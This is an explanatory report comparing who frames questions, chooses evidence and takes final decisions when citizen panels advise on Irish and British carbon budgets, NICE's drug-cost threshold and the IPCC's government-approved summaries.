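The committee turned the citizens' principles into a programme. The citizens had backed a higher carbon tax without naming a figure, and the committee proposed €80 a tonne by 2030, over the opposition of Sinn Féin and the left-wing People Before Profit. It also called for a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 and for five-year carbon budgets, which limit total emissions in each period. It did not adopt the tax on farm emissions. In May 2019 the lower house declared a climate and biodiversity emergency, and the government published a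 Climate Action Plan the next month, as Devaney and colleagues recount.

Under Ireland's 2021 climate act, the Climate Change Advisory Council proposes carbon budgets, the minister may alter them before they go to the government, and both houses of parliament must approve them. The first two budgets together must put the country on course for a 51% cut in emissions from 2018 levels by 2030. In October 2021 the Council proposed 295 million tonnes for 2021–25 and 200 million for 2026–30, and parliament approved both unchanged in April 2022.

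This is close to what the citizens voted for. Their ballot described an independent body that would "propose ambitious 5 year national and sectoral targets" for the state to carry out. Some members wanted the body to *set* the targets, but Laffoy explained that the listed powers were only examples, and "propose" stayed. The act is weaker than the ballot in two ways. The ballot suggested that the body could take the state to court, but the Council cannot. Ministers, not the Council, divide the national limit among sectors. In July 2022 they asked farming for a 25% cut, about half the national figure.

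The clearest link between the citizens and these changes is the parliamentary committee, which was set up to consider their report and adopted their idea of five-year targets. The other changes had other sources too. Ireland already had an expert council when the citizens met, and Britain had been setting carbon budgets for nearly a decade. The 51% figure came from the 2020 coalition agreement, which the Green Party strongly influenced. The Council had itself asked for a higher carbon tax. The government left the rate at €20 in its October 2018 budget, six months after the Assembly's report, and raised it to €26 a year later, once the committee had reported. A 2020 law set annual increases to €100 by 2030. Poorer households pay the tax and receive higher welfare payments as compensation, which meets the members' second condition more loosely than an exemption would. The timing suggests that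 the citizens' vote helped mainly by giving politicians a reason to negotiate, and that the negotiation did more than the vote to raise the tax.

The law has so far changed procedure more than emissions. In May 2025 Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency projected that emissions would fall by at most 23% by 2030.

### Who decided what in Ireland

Parliament framed the question. Laffoy and her advisers used public submissions and members' requests to narrow it to three sectors. The advisers chose most of the evidence, though members had a say through the steering group.

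The citizens judged which kinds of cost were fair, but not how large those costs should be. Politicians chose the 51% emissions cut and wrote it into law, the expert council turned it into carbon budgets, and ministers decided how much each sector had to cut. The Oireachtas makes the final decision on each budget. It has given citizens no part in setting later budgets, so the panel's role ended with its report.

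### Climate Assembly UK

In 2019, soon after Britain adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK to recommend how to reach it. The organisers wrote to 30,000 households and drew 108 members by lottery, with quotas that included attitudes to climate change (the French Convention had no quota for attitudes). Members met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last of them online because of Covid. The process cost about £520,000, most of it from two charitable foundations.

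Four expert leads planned the evidence and helped to choose speakers: Chris Stark, then chief executive of the Climate Change Committee, and the academics Jim Watson, Lorraine Whitmarsh and Rebecca Willis. The Committee was already linked to the panel through Stark, although it did not run it.

The members' final report, published in September 2020, recorded 95% support for offshore wind, 81% for solar power and 78% for onshore wind, but only 34% for nuclear power. To cover more topics, the organisers had split the members into three groups for part of the programme, and only about 35 people heard the evidence on travel and voted on it. Of these, 80% (fewer than 30 people) wanted taxes that rise as people fly more often and further, and 86% wanted a rapid end to sales of the most polluting vehicles. Members also accepted eating 20–40% less meat and dairy, provided that the change was voluntary.

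The government had no duty to follow the panel's recommendations or respond to each one. Two months after the report, it brought forward the end of new petrol and diesel car sales to 2030, but it had already announced a consultation on a 2035 date while the panel was still meeting. It went against the panel on nuclear power, and in July 2025 it committed public money to a new plant, Sizewell C. The use of the results that is easiest to trace is in the Climate Change Committee's December 2020 advice on the sixth carbon budget, where the committee used them to judge how far people might change their diets and travel.

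### The Committee's own panel

Britain's carbon budgets also cover five years. The Committee recommends a level, ministers propose one, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. Ministers can propose a higher or lower level than the Committee advises, according to *Analysis* by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a non-profit organisation. In its work on the sixth budget, the Committee found that 32% of emission cuts up to 2035 would have to come from households, through changes such as buying electric cars. For the seventh, covering 2038–42, it wanted to know what would make those changes affordable.

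The polling company Ipsos recruited 26 people from in and around Birmingham to fill quotas on age, income, ethnicity, politics and other traits. It did not hold a lottery, so this is a citizen panel only in a looser sense than the others here. Members met for a total of 24 hours over seven workshops in 2024, with a break when the government called a general election. Design, delivery and evaluation cost £163,000, and the Committee's staff and outside specialists gave time worth about 30% more.

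The Committee asked what vision of net zero members could support, and what would make it accessible and affordable. The household changes were already fixed, but members could say which policies should bring them about and who should pay. By 2035 every new car would be electric, and heat pumps or other clean systems would replace gas and oil boilers as they wore out. By 2050 people would drive about 10% less and eat 35% less meat and 20% less dairy. Flights would grow by 25% instead of an expected 65%.

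For heating and cars, the Committee used a computer model to estimate what different policies would cost five invented households. It showed members two packages, "orange" and "purple", which differed in who would get grants and how the state would fund them. Members preferred neither overall, so the Committee's team combined the elements they liked into a third, and 23 of the 26 said they could support it. The Committee had planned to run the preferred package through the model, show members the costs and ask whether they still wanted it, but after the election there were only five days between the relevant workshops, which was too little time. Members therefore endorsed the package without seeing its modelled costs, much as the French members had voted without a total for emissions.

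### What members accepted and resisted

Bailey, Fotiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Citizens' Panel for an accessible and affordable household vision of Net Zero*, report that panel members accepted the household changes if the government made them affordable. Members supported end dates for sales of petrol cars and gas boilers. They cared much more about the upfront price of a heat pump than about later savings. They wanted grants for everyone, with larger ones for people on low incomes, so that households could recover the extra cost within three to five years. They preferred to fund the grants through general taxation rather than higher gas prices. They saw flying as optional and, like Climate Assembly UK, were more willing to make those who fly most pay. They disliked road pricing and charges for driving in low-emission zones, which they saw as punitive.

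During the process, members went from disagreeing about grants for electric cars to deciding against them. They also came to accept higher petrol and diesel taxes, which they had earlier seen as penalising people who could not yet switch. Bailey and colleagues attribute the second change largely to information that electric cars would soon cost no more to buy than petrol ones. The same expectation counted against grants, and one member reasoned that no grant was needed "if we're correct" about prices. This information was a forecast, so if it proves wrong, members' reasons for refusing grants and accepting the taxes will no longer hold.

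The Committee also supplied much of the evidence. Bailey and colleagues list 18 specialists, seven of whom worked for the Committee, including both listed for home heating. An oversight group of 11 outsiders, chaired by Willis, advised on the framing and on which specialists to invite.

### What the Committee did with the results

In *Evaluation of a citizens' panel for an accessible and affordable household vision*, MacGillivray and Livesey (2025) trace how the Climate Change Committee used the panel's findings. Staff began presenting them to the Committee in August 2024, six months before it published *The Seventh Carbon Budget*, its advice to the government. The advice has boxes on the panel for each of the four sectors and uses the findings throughout its chapter on households. The Committee also ran the panel members' combined package through its model. However, according to a notice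 in the Committee's *Citizens’ Panel for an accessible and affordable household vision of Net Zero*, the findings do not represent the Committee's views.

The evaluators conclude that the panel met all five of its objectives and had a "very clear impact" on the parts of the advice about households. They do not credit it with government measures that members would have liked, such as more money for heat pump grants, because ministers had announced or were already developing them. They say only that the panel may have indirectly influenced an advertising campaign for heat pumps and a wider choice of ways to pay for them.

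The evaluators' evidence on learning is weaker. Almost all members said they felt well enough informed to contribute, and their average confidence that the Committee would use their input was 88 out of 100, with two members below 50. The confidence score measures trust in the Committee, which may be well placed, but not what members understood. The evaluators were also paid from the panel's budget and sat in its weekly management meetings, so their finding that the Committee's heavy involvement did not compromise the panel's independence deserves less weight than their tracing of the text, which anyone can check against the published advice.

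Emma Pinchbeck, the Committee's chief executive, went further and told the *Guardian* that the Committee could see no evidence that the public wanted it to slow down. A panel of 26 people from one area cannot establish that, particularly when its organisers asked it how to make the changes affordable, not how fast to make them.

### The vote of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, put the seventh budget before Parliament at the level the Committee had advised, 535 million tonnes over five years, or about 87% below 1990 emissions. Miliband (2026), in *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, a written statement to MPs, justified the figure by energy security, jobs, health and the Paris climate agreement, and did not mention the panel. He promised that the plan for meeting the budget would follow once Parliament had approved the number, so MPs voted on the total before seeing the policies,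 which were what the panel had discussed.

The House of Lords approved the order on 23 June but voted 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret. The statement, published in UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), objects to higher energy prices and to cuts in meat and dairy consumption, among other things. The panel had accepted the meat and dairy cuts as a starting point. The Commons approved the order the next day by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows no Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green MP voting against and no Conservative or Reform UK MP voting in favour. The order became law on 26 June.

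Parliament had more information than in 2021, when the sixth budget passed without a full Commons debate. Piers Forster, a member of the Committee, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that ministers had then relied on the Committee's report and offered no detailed plan of their own. This time the government published its own assessment of several possible levels and reached the same conclusion as the Committee. The panel influenced the advice about how to meet the budget, but nothing in this sequence suggests that it affected the budget's level.

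### A panel before the experts, or inside their work

Climate Assembly UK could consider a wide range of issues because no expert body controlled it. It gave the Committee views that the Committee had not asked for, including that most assembly members did not want nuclear power. But the members chose among broad options with little information on who would pay, and nobody who received the report had to use it.

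The Committee was certain to read its panel's findings. Staff attended the workshops, and the findings reached the drafters within weeks. Panel members could also weigh one family's heating bill against another's taxes, which Climate Assembly UK lacked the modelling to do. But the Committee decided what the panel could discuss, provided most of the figures and chose how to use the answers. A panel run by the body that will use its findings is well suited to finding out on what terms people would accept a plan, but poorly placed to reject the plan. A body that wants to know whether people would reject its plan needs someone else to run the panel or write its question.

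The British division of authority differs between the two panels mainly on the first two questions:

| | Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | The Committee's panel, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who framed the question? | Six Commons committees, within the legal net zero target | The Committee, with Ipsos and an outside oversight group |
| Who chose the evidence? | Four expert leads, one of them the Committee's chief executive | Mostly the Committee, which supplied the cost model and many of the speakers |
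| Who set the acceptable level of risk or cost? | Parliament set the target; members said which ways of reaching it they would accept | The Committee advised on the level of the budget; members said who should bear the cost |
| Who took the final decision? | Ministers and Parliament, with no duty to follow the panel | Ministers and Parliament, who adopted the Committee's figure |

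## Drug funding in England: NICE, its citizen panels and ministers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has more power than climate councils, whose proposed figures politicians can alter. When NICE recommends a medicine, the National Health Service (NHS) in England must by law pay for it. Since its creation in 1999, NICE has repeatedly asked groups of ordinary people which values should guide these decisions. In 2026 ministers took control of the most important number in the process, the cost above which a treatment is normally considered too expensive.

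### How NICE decides on a drug

Specialists call this work health technology assessment. NICE does it in two stages, described in *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019). First, an independent academic group reviews the evidence, relying heavily on the manufacturer's submission, and estimates how much the drug costs relative to the extra health it brings. Then an independent committee weighs that estimate against testimony from doctors and patients, responses to public consultation and ethical considerations, and makes a recommendation.

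NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. A questionnaire records how well people can walk, look after themselves and carry on their usual activities, and how much pain and anxiety or depression they have. Researchers turn the answers into a score, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The scores reflect how members of the public rate each state of health, not how patients rate their own. Five years at a score of 0.5 equal 2.5 QALYs.

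Suppose a new drug costs £12,800 more than the current treatment and raises a patient's score from 0.5 to 0.7 for two years. The gain is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 QALYs, so the cost per QALY is £12,800 ÷ 0.4, or £32,000. From 2004 NICE normally accepted drugs that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so this one would have been too expensive, but it falls within the new range of £25,000 to £35,000. The new upper limit raises the maximum extra cost for this drug from £12,000 to £14,000.

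The range is a guide, and a committee may go above it if it gives reasons. It exists because the NHS gets no extra money when NICE approves a drug, so other care has to be cut. If that care would have produced one QALY for every £20,000, the £12,800 spent on this patient would have given other patients 0.64 QALYs, while this patient gains 0.4. Those other patients are usually invisible, but some wrote letters during a dispute over beta interferon, a drug for multiple sclerosis. In an interview for *NICE* (Atkinson and Sheard, 2025), a history of the institute, a former official who handled the press during the dispute remembered that letters backing the patients' campaign were far outnumbered by letters from people with the disease whom the drug would not help. They feared that it would take money from their physiotherapy.

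Committees have had lay members from the start. At the first meeting, some doctors and academics objected that they saw patients all the time and already knew what patients thought. The first four patient representatives were or had been chief executives of charities, so they were used to speaking up in a room of specialists. They persuaded NICE to let patients testify in person as well as in writing. Patient groups choose these witnesses, who answer the committee's questions but do not join the final discussion. NICE has had to be careful about this arrangement because drug companies fund some patient groups. Lay members help a committee understand what an illness is like, but they are not a citizen panel.

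The first, technical stage also contains value judgements, which makes it hard to leave facts to experts and values to everyone else. In 1999 NICE let committees consider a drug's effect on economic productivity. It has since excluded this from the calculation, so committees can no longer decide how much it matters that a treatment gets people back to work.

### The Citizens Council

By the early 2000s NICE had refused a flu drug and looked likely to refuse others, and the government worried about public support. Chris Ham, an adviser in the health department, was keen on citizens' juries. NICE's clinical director, Peter Littlejohns, recalled that NICE did not want members of the public second-guessing its committees on particular drugs. It therefore set up a standing Citizens Council of 30 people to answer general questions about values. NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, explained the reason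 in the foreword to the Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008), writing that NICE and its committees were qualified to make scientific judgements but had "no special legitimacy" to impose their own social values.

The Council's planners considered drawing members at random from the electoral register but decided to advertise instead. A contractor then chose among the applicants so that the Council resembled the population of England and Wales. NICE barred doctors, nurses and representatives of patient groups and lobbying organisations. Members served for three years, with a third leaving each year, and NICE drew lots to choose the first ten to leave. Because its members were not selected at random, the Council was a citizen panel only in the looser sense. The head of the Patients Association told the BMJ that the Council was a token gesture.

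NICE set the Citizens Council's questions, which usually came from the work of NICE's committees, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016). At the first meeting, in November 2002, members discussed what NICE should take into account when judging clinical need. Later subjects included age, health inequalities, payments to encourage healthy behaviour, and the balance between fairness and efficiency. The last report, on the use of anonymised care records, is dated November 2015 in NICE's archive.

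After each meeting, NICE published the Council's report for comment and took it to its board. The conclusions fed into a document called *Social Value Judgements* and did not go to the committee considering any particular drug. The first edition, in 2005, set out 13 principles for NICE's committees. In the 2008 edition, NICE told committees that all guidance should follow the document's principles, though Charlton found that the wording still left them plenty of discretion.

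People inside NICE disagreed about what the Council achieved. Rawlins and the economist Tony Culyer, a member of the board, wrote in 2004 that it had directly influenced their thinking about age. The health economist Alan Williams had argued to the Council that reducing inequalities in lifetime health required discrimination against the old, and he reckoned that he convinced only about a third of the members. Years later, Culyer told Atkinson and Sheard that he did not think the Council had ever changed the board very much. He said its main success was to reassure the board that it was right, and that it was "very expensive".

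The meeting on severity in early 2008 is a fair test of whether the board would have listened to bad news as well as reassurance. NICE asked members whether it should take the severity of a disease into account and, if so, whether committees should consider it alongside the other evidence or build it into the QALY calculation. At first, 20 of the 26 members present said NICE should consider severity, but only six were ready to choose a method, and they split evenly. Members then heard from economists, a patient representative and NICE staff, and filled in the quality-of-life questionnaire themselves. One member, a cheerful wheelchair user, got a negative score, which by this measure meant she would be better off dead.

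In its final vote, the Council backed considering severity by 24 to 2, but all 24 opposed putting it into the QALY. They thought the calculation already reflected severity to some extent and that another weighting would make decisions harder to understand. A year later, after protests over its refusal of several cancer drugs, NICE told committees to consider giving extra weight to QALYs gained by people near the end of life, which raised the effective limit for such drugs to £50,000 per QALY. In 2022 it replaced that rule with fixed weights for severe disease, the kind of formula the Council had rejected. NICE was entitled to do this because the Council was only advisory, but public protest seems to have influenced it more than the considered view of its own panel.

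### What the ethnographers saw

NICE brought in Celia Davies, Margaret Wetherell and Elizabeth Barnett, researchers from the Open University, to study the Council's first four meetings. They interviewed members, watched the organisers at work and analysed video recordings. The transcript of the first meeting alone runs to 28,857 lines, according to *Doing deliberation*, a chapter of their 2006 book. On the second morning of that meeting, members sent the facilitators out of the room to work out what NICE wanted from them. NICE's managers later told the story as proof of the Council's independence, but it also shows how vague the question was.

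In a more serious incident, a member complained that people "use ethnic minorities, disabilities when it suits them", and most of the group clapped. The facilitators put off discussing it. When the researchers counted contributions, they found that the four members from ethnic minorities had spoken significantly less than average. Matching the Council's demographic make-up to the population's did not give its members an equal hearing.

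NICE changed the format after the first meeting, and the researchers found that members deliberated more. *Better by design?* (2006) explains that the researchers had given NICE substantial feedback between the second and third meetings, so they were partly measuring the effect of their own advice. *Reframing citizen deliberation* (2006) gives their mixed overall judgement, which covers only the early meetings. Members enjoyed the work, and NICE found uses for the reports, but anyone looking in them for citizens' values reconciled by reasoning "would emerge disappointed". The 2008 report on severity gives a clear answer with reasons, perhaps because NICE had by then learnt to ask a narrower question.

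### Ontario's alternative

The American philosopher Norman Daniels, whose theory of fair procedure NICE had adopted, thought the public should deliberate about individual decisions as well as general values. Ontario, Canada, tried this with its Citizens' Reference Panel on Health Technologies, which advised the province's expert committee. The organisers wrote to 3,500 residents, got 163 positive replies and drew 14 members by lottery, one from each health region. At five one-day meetings in 2009 and 2010, the panel discussed both general values and particular technologies, such as screening for bowel and breast cancer. The committee explicitly used the panel's input on three of the five technologies, according to Abelson, Wagner and colleagues in *Consulting Ontario citizens to inform the evaluation of health technologies*. In a later study, *Assessing the Impacts of Citizen Deliberations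 on the Health Technology Process*, Abelson, Bombard and colleagues (2013) found effects on all five, but they included cases in which the panel only made the experts more aware of an issue. They thought direct contact between the panel and the committee had helped. Several researchers worked on both studies and had helped to choose the panel's topics, and the committee may have used the panel's input without changing its decisions. Still, the Ontario experience weakens NICE's reason for keeping citizens away from individual cases, because the panel commented on particular technologies without taking over the experts' job.

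### From the Council to NICE Listens

The Citizens Council gradually fell out of use as fixed rules, such as the one on end-of-life drugs, replaced general principles. In January 2020 NICE replaced *Social Value Judgements* with a shorter document. Charlton (2021) found in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* that text about procedure grew from 15% of the 2008 edition to 45% of the new document, while text about the grounds for decisions shrank from 50% to 32%.

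The Council's successor, NICE Listens, recruits a new group for each subject and hires an outside firm to run it. NICE has held four dialogues this way since 2021, on health inequalities, environmental sustainability, the choice of topics for guidance and, in 2025, severe disease.

The 2025 group considered the severity modifier, a set of weights that NICE introduced in 2022. NICE estimates how many QALYs people lose because of a disease. If they lose 12 to 18, or 85% to 95% of what they could otherwise expect, NICE multiplies the gain from a treatment by 1.2. For larger losses, it multiplies the gain by 1.7. The invented drug's gain of 0.4 QALYs becomes 0.48 with the lower weight and 0.68 with the higher. Its cost per QALY falls from £32,000 to about £26,700 or £18,800, so either weight would have brought it within the old limit.

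The Social Agency ran the dialogue and describes it in its final report, *NICE Listens*. A recruitment company found 30 people through its own lists and social media, filling quotas for age, sex, ethnicity, income and other traits on a first come, first served basis rather than by lottery. Twenty-three people finished the four workshops, which took ten hours in total between July and September 2025. They heard four specialists with different views of the modifier, questioned two members of NICE's committees, and played the part of a committee. In the last workshop they discussed draft statements that the firm had written from the earlier sessions. NICE set the objectives and commented on the materials.

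Most participants accepted from the start that severe disease deserved extra weight. They associated severity mainly with pain, suffering and death, and cared more about quality of life than length of life. Learning that money for a new drug is taken from other care changed their minds most. Many then wanted NICE to use the severity modifier sparingly, for treatments that work very well. They were surprised that NICE does not know which services lose money. Many were sceptical about small extensions of life for people already close to death, and some thought palliative care was a better use of the money.

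Participants found the cut-offs and weights in NICE's severity modifier arbitrary, and some asked why NICE did not use a sliding scale. They strongly supported giving extra weight to treatments that stop a disease from becoming severe, but disagreed about whether to make the modifier more generous. Most opposed extra weight for disadvantaged groups, though a few younger participants from ethnic minorities thought it essential. With only 23 participants, the panel could easily have included no one who held that view.

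Of the 20 participants who filled in the closing questionnaire, 16 thought they definitely or mostly had enough information, but only ten expected their input to make a difference. NICE answered that it planned no immediate change to the modifier. It passed several of the questions, including whether weights of 1.2 and 1.7 are right, to a larger study of public preferences. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), the health department is a partner in this study, which began its main phase in January 2026 and is due to publish its final report by the end of 2027.

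### The same question in a survey

An industry-funded survey had already asked a representative sample of 990 people about severity. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026) reports the results. The researchers asked respondents how many people they would have to help in one group to match helping a given number in another. The median respondent gave more weight to patients as their loss of health grew, up to a loss of about 65%, after which the weight levelled off. NICE gives no extra weight on this measure until the loss reaches 85%. At almost every level of severity, respondents also valued health gains more highly than NICE does.

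The survey points towards a more generous modifier, but participants in the dialogue reached no agreement that it should be more generous. Drug companies would gain from a more generous modifier, which is a reason to check the survey's methods but not to dismiss its results. The findings may differ because the dialogue gave people several weeks to think about the care that would be lost elsewhere in the NHS, while the survey only asked them to choose between two groups of patients. The dialogue also brought out people's reasons in a way that a survey of this kind cannot. However, a few dozen paid volunteers cannot show how common a view is or what number should replace 1.2. The larger study is supposed to provide both the numbers and the reasons behind them.

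### Ministers take over the threshold

On 1 December 2025, ten weeks after the last workshop, the government announced that NICE's standard range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. The increase was part of a medicines deal with the United States, which had been pressing other countries to pay more for drugs and agreed in return to exempt British medicines from import tariffs. NICE (2025) said the aim was to improve conditions for pharmaceutical companies in Britain. It expected to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, on top of about 70. Its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, accepted that it was right for the government to decide how much to spend on health in a tax-funded service.

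NICE could not apply the new range until the law changed. On 9 December the government opened a five-week consultation on giving ministers the power to tell NICE what threshold to use. It had already announced the first use of that power. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) records 203 responses, of which 80 came from professionals, 76 from organisations and 47 from individuals.

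| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the power to the standard threshold | 24% | 57% |
| Apply it to all NICE guidance that recommends spending | 34% | 53% |
| Drop NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a ministerial direction | 14% | 76% |

The first row is hard to interpret because people disagreed for opposite reasons. Many did not want ministers to have the power at all. Among businesses, 62% disagreed with the limit, and those who explained why often wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. On the second proposal, 89% of businesses agreed. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not measure public opinion, but opposition to dropping the duty to consult came from every type of respondent.

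Among those who gave written reasons on the first question, 40% raised political interference. Respondents also worried about NICE's independence and that the money for more expensive drugs would come from other patients' care. The government replied that the threshold was "a matter of public policy", because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. NICE would keep control of its other methods. The government also argued that NICE could not meaningfully consult on the threshold's level, since ministers would now decide it, but could still consult on how to put a change into practice. The regulations took effect on 24 March 2026 and cover NICE's decisions on new drugs, including those for very rare diseases.

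Ministers have a better claim than NICE's appointed board to choose the threshold, because voters can remove them. Rawlins had said that NICE had no special legitimacy on social values, and Charlton found that its published principles gave no clear factual or ethical reason for £20,000 to £30,000. But the threshold is also supposed to reflect how much health the NHS loses when it moves money to a new drug, which is a factual question. If the threshold is too high, each approval at the limit does more harm than good, whoever sets it. A trade negotiation is a poor way to find the right number, so the objection about interference is stronger against how ministers chose it than against their right to choose it. NICE's committees still make the decisions on individual drugs.

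Dearden (2026) announced a court action by campaigners against the change in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*, and Salud y Fármacos' *Activistas presentan una impugnación legal por «apropiación ilegal de poder»* (2026) records a legal challenge alleging that the change is an unlawful seizure of power. In November 2026 the drug industry's trade association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold, as Marshall (2026) reported in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. The estimate does not cover patients who would lose out. Estimating their number would require the information that the 2025 participants were surprised to find missing.

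### Authority over drugs, values and the threshold

When NICE assesses a single drug, it considers value for money to the health service and leaves out most effects on the wider economy. The manufacturer supplies much of the evidence, and independent academics check it. The committee decides whether the drug is worth its cost, within the threshold, and the NHS must fund any drug it recommends.

Citizens are involved earlier and have less power. NICE wrote the questions for the Council and NICE Listens, and its staff and contractors selected most of the speakers. Both groups could say which patients deserved priority, but NICE did not have to use their views.

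Ministers now decide the threshold, and citizens had no part in setting the new one. The 2025 participants learnt about the old range only as background, and the organisers treated its level as outside their remit. Some participants suggested raising it anyway, although they also worried about the care that would be lost. The larger preference study may not give citizens a say in the threshold either. When NICE was asked in May 2026 whether the study's findings would influence threshold policy, it said only that they could inform the weights for severity.

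## The IPCC and the Global Assembly

The climate councils and NICE each advise one country, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments. The UN's weather and environment agencies founded it in 1988 to report what research shows about climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. The IPCC does no research of its own, and no ordinary citizens take part in its work. The Global Assembly, a worldwide citizen panel, met in 2021 and again in 2026, but no government has to consider its views.

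### How the IPCC divides the work

Every six or seven years the IPCC publishes a full assessment in three volumes, one each on the physical climate, the effects of climate change, and mitigation, which means cutting emissions. The latest complete one, the sixth, took 782 authors, who drew on 66,000 scientific articles and received almost 200,000 review comments. IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure for each volume:

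1. Experts meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to produce the report, and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of climate experts, whom the governments elect, chooses among them and can add others.
3. The authors assess the published research and write the chapters. Experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments on the second.
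4. The working group's co-chairs lead the drafting of a Summary for Policymakers, usually about 30 pages long. Governments comment in writing, then meet for about a week to approve it line by line.
5. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

Acceptance therefore differs from approval. The chapters remain the authors' responsibility, and accepting them means only agreeing that they give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. The one exception is that the authors may change a chapter to match the approved summary, but they must list the changes.

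Governments can use the first step to hide a subject. According to *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in an outline. Authors still have a lot of freedom in how they treat each topic, and they work without governments until the review.

Under the written rules for the approval meeting, the lead authors only "should be consulted" on whether the summary matches the chapters, but in practice they have a veto over wording. They sit on the podium and say whether each proposed change fits the evidence, and the IPCC could not overrule them without inviting severe criticism. But governments work by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence until somebody rewrites or removes it. Authors can therefore block unsupported sentences but cannot prevent governments from removing well-supported ones. As a last resort, they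 can resign. Later in 2014, authors threatened to do so when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from another summary, and the delegates found a compromise.

Governments also participate very unequally, despite their formal equality. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, counted the interventions that reporters recorded when governments approved the three summaries of the sixth assessment. About 100 governments usually attend such meetings, but only about 30 take part regularly. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions.

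### Berlin, April 2014

Representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the mitigation summary for the IPCC's fifth assessment. The draft divided countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had grown. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, wrote in *At the IPCC*, published in the London Review of Books, that emissions from the upper-middle-income group had soared in the previous decade.

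Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, had required emission cuts only from a fixed list of developed countries, and the income groups did not match that list. China, Brazil, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that objected, David Victor, one of the authors, told National Geographic (2014). The first three were upper-middle-income countries, and Saudi Arabia was a high-income one, like the United States.

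The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes a side meeting in which governments and authors argued over the income groups for three days. The authors said that published research widely used income, that it explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that four groups captured the differences between countries best. A division into developed and developing countries would also have hidden how little the poorest countries emit. Opponents answered that sorting countries by income at one date was biased and ignored history, and that a World Bank classification had no place in climate policy. They also said openly that negotiators would use the summary in the talks on a new agreement.

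On the last day the authors offered to remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on method, while keeping four similar groups. Several countries refused. On Friday evening the co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer reported the deadlock and proposed deleting four figures, three that used income groups and one that used regions, and the meeting agreed. The side meeting could not agree on replacement text either, so the authors proposed deleting the related paragraphs. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others then objected to keeping even a reference to the chapters containing the material, and governments deleted two such references. Britain, the United States, Mexico, Madagascar, Saint Lucia and other governments regretted that the summary would leave out relevant findings.

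The figures and the evidence behind them stayed in the full report, and the authors later published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. According to the IPCC's record of the meeting, Saudi Arabia registered reservations about income groupings in the report too.

Income was a good way to explain emissions, but that does not settle who should cut first, which was what the delegates cared about. A grouping by historical emissions would have been just as factual and would have pointed to different countries. Hughes found the same split in the written comments on the draft, where developed countries mostly asked for more emphasis on present and future emissions, and developing countries for more emphasis on past ones. The choice of categories was a political judgement as well as a scientific one, and the objectors had reason to contest it. But deleting the figures left policymakers with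 no breakdown of emissions by type of country, which is hard to defend on either side's argument.

The summary's section on international cooperation fared worse. Stavins, the economist who co-led the section, reports in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that delegates cut almost 75% of the text in a meeting that began at about 11 p.m. Several delegates were climate negotiators, so they were approving an assessment of agreements that they or their colleagues had made. Stavins called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest and urged the IPCC to direct readers to the documents that governments do not edit. The three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) that the authors had agreed to the final text and that it showed the current consensus between governments. Both accounts can be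 true, since authors will usually accept a shortened text if the alternative is no text.

### What approval changes and what it buys

Berlin was an extreme case, and the carbon budget survived opposition at an earlier meeting. This budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it in September 2013, when governments met to approve the summary on the physical climate, and it was reportedly the last part of that summary to win approval. *Changing climate change* explains that the IPCC authors had expected resistance and prepared the chapter text for it.

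Researchers who followed one summary through all its drafts found that most revisions came before the approval meeting, when the authors responded to written comments, and that these revisions made the text clearer and more rigorous. Changes at the meeting had more to do with policy relevance, the range of examples and the nuances of expert judgement. Hughes finds that governments mostly substitute words or reorder sentences, sometimes for the better. But some substitutions matter a lot. During approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia asked at least seven times for the word "unabated" before references to emissions or fossil fuels, which would limit a statement to fuels burned without capturing the carbon. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53.

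Other researchers found that governments' requests for changes to the same summary succeeded more often when the authors included their own nationals. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments, so this advantage probably favours countries that already have the most influence.

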